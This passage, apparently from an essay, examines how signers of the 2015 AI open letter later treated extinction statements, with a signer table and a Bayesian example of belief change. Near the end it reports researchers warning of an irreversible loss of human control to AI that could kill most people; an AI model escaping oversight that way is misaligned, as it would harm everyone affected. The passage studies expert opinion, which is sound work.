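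LeCun also has a technical reason to think there is time. In an interview with James Manyika of Google, who had signed the extinction statement, he discussed self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). The hope is that a system that predicts well will have understood the structure behind the data. LeCun concentrated on video because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". Video turned out to be much harder than text, partly because people and animals are so much less predictable than falling objects. On this view, the impressive progress of systems trained mainly on text is weaker evidence than it seems that anyone is close to building a machine that understands the world. That would be an argument about timing, and it would not make such a machine any safer once somebody built it.

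Neither Etzioni nor Dietterich is among the names the Center shows. In 2016, at the end of his exchange with Dafoe and Russell about whether experts were worried, Etzioni wrote that time would tell.

| 2015 signer | Extinction statement (2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz | Signed | Not among the signers named |
| Selman | Signed | Not among the signers named |
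| Dietterich | Not among the names shown | Not among the signers named |
| Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Hinton | Signed | Signed |
| LeCun | Did not sign | Not among the signers named |
| Etzioni | Not among the names shown | Not among the signers named |

The right-hand column is much less reliable than the middle one. The statement had 71,390 signatures in July 2026, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition, but the Institute's announcements name only a few dozen people. Any of the five others could be among the unnamed signers.

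Even if Etzioni's absence were confirmed, it would be hard to interpret. Of the ten prominent 2015 signers from MIRI and Bostrom's institute, who had worked at the centre of this subject, only five are among the names shown for 2023, and Bostrom is not one of them. A sceptic might also decline to sign the 2025 statement because he sees no point in prohibiting something he does not expect to exist.

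### Reading 2015 through later views

Horvitz and Bengio signed a warning about extinction in 2023. We can't tell from their signatures whether they had believed in the risk all along and feigned calm in interviews, or had changed their minds, because a researcher would have signed in either case.

An honest change of mind could also be large. Suppose that in 2015 one researcher put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million. Both then watch machines learn to write fluent prose and working programs. Both consider what they have seen 100 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this:

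new odds = old odds × 100

The first researcher's odds go from 1 to 999 to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. The second ends up at about one in 10,000. In 2015 both would have truthfully told a reporter that the risk was very small. After seeing the same evidence and drawing the same lesson from it, the first would now sound rather like Hinton, while the second would still sound like a sceptic. The factor of 100 is invented, and real people also disagree about what the evidence means, which would drive them further apart.

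What a signer wrote before the new evidence arrived is a much better guide to what he believed then than what he has said since. Horvitz expressed doubt about runaway AI, and support for studying it, in the 2009 panel report, the 2014 memo and two versions of an essay in 2015. About a year after the letter, one of Bengio's students commented that Bengio had already "moved on this issue". If that is right, his views did change, but the change began well before ChatGPT. Russell, by contrast, claimed that senior colleagues were privately worried. This may be true of some signers, but he named nobody.

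LeCun's consistency is also weak evidence about what he believed in 2015. It fits the simple view that he doubted the danger then and still does, but his interview from that year already established his doubt at the time, and more precisely, because it includes his call for precautions. He has also been a famous sceptic for a decade and has a reputation to defend, so he might hold his position for longer than the evidence justifies.

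AI researchers' incentives have also changed since 2015, when they had reasons to sound calm because hype had previously led to funding cuts. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" ahead of the company's stock market flotation. Axios pointed out that influential figures had been saying similar things for years, which makes the marketing theory less convincing. Still, an AI company's employee has an interest in calling its product terrifyingly powerful, just as an academic has an interest in calling it harmless.

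Brustein (2023) looked back at the 2015 letter in Bloomberg Businessweek just after the pause letter appeared, when a journalist had reason to look for early signs of dread. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, he found the documents from San Juan "predominantly upbeat".

People who were worried in 2015 have changed their minds as well. Paul Christiano signed the letter as a graduate student at Berkeley and later became a leading researcher on AI safety. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long believed AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and warned that most people could die. Nobody takes this as proof that he secretly expected it in 2015, and there is no better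 reason to think that Horvitz did.
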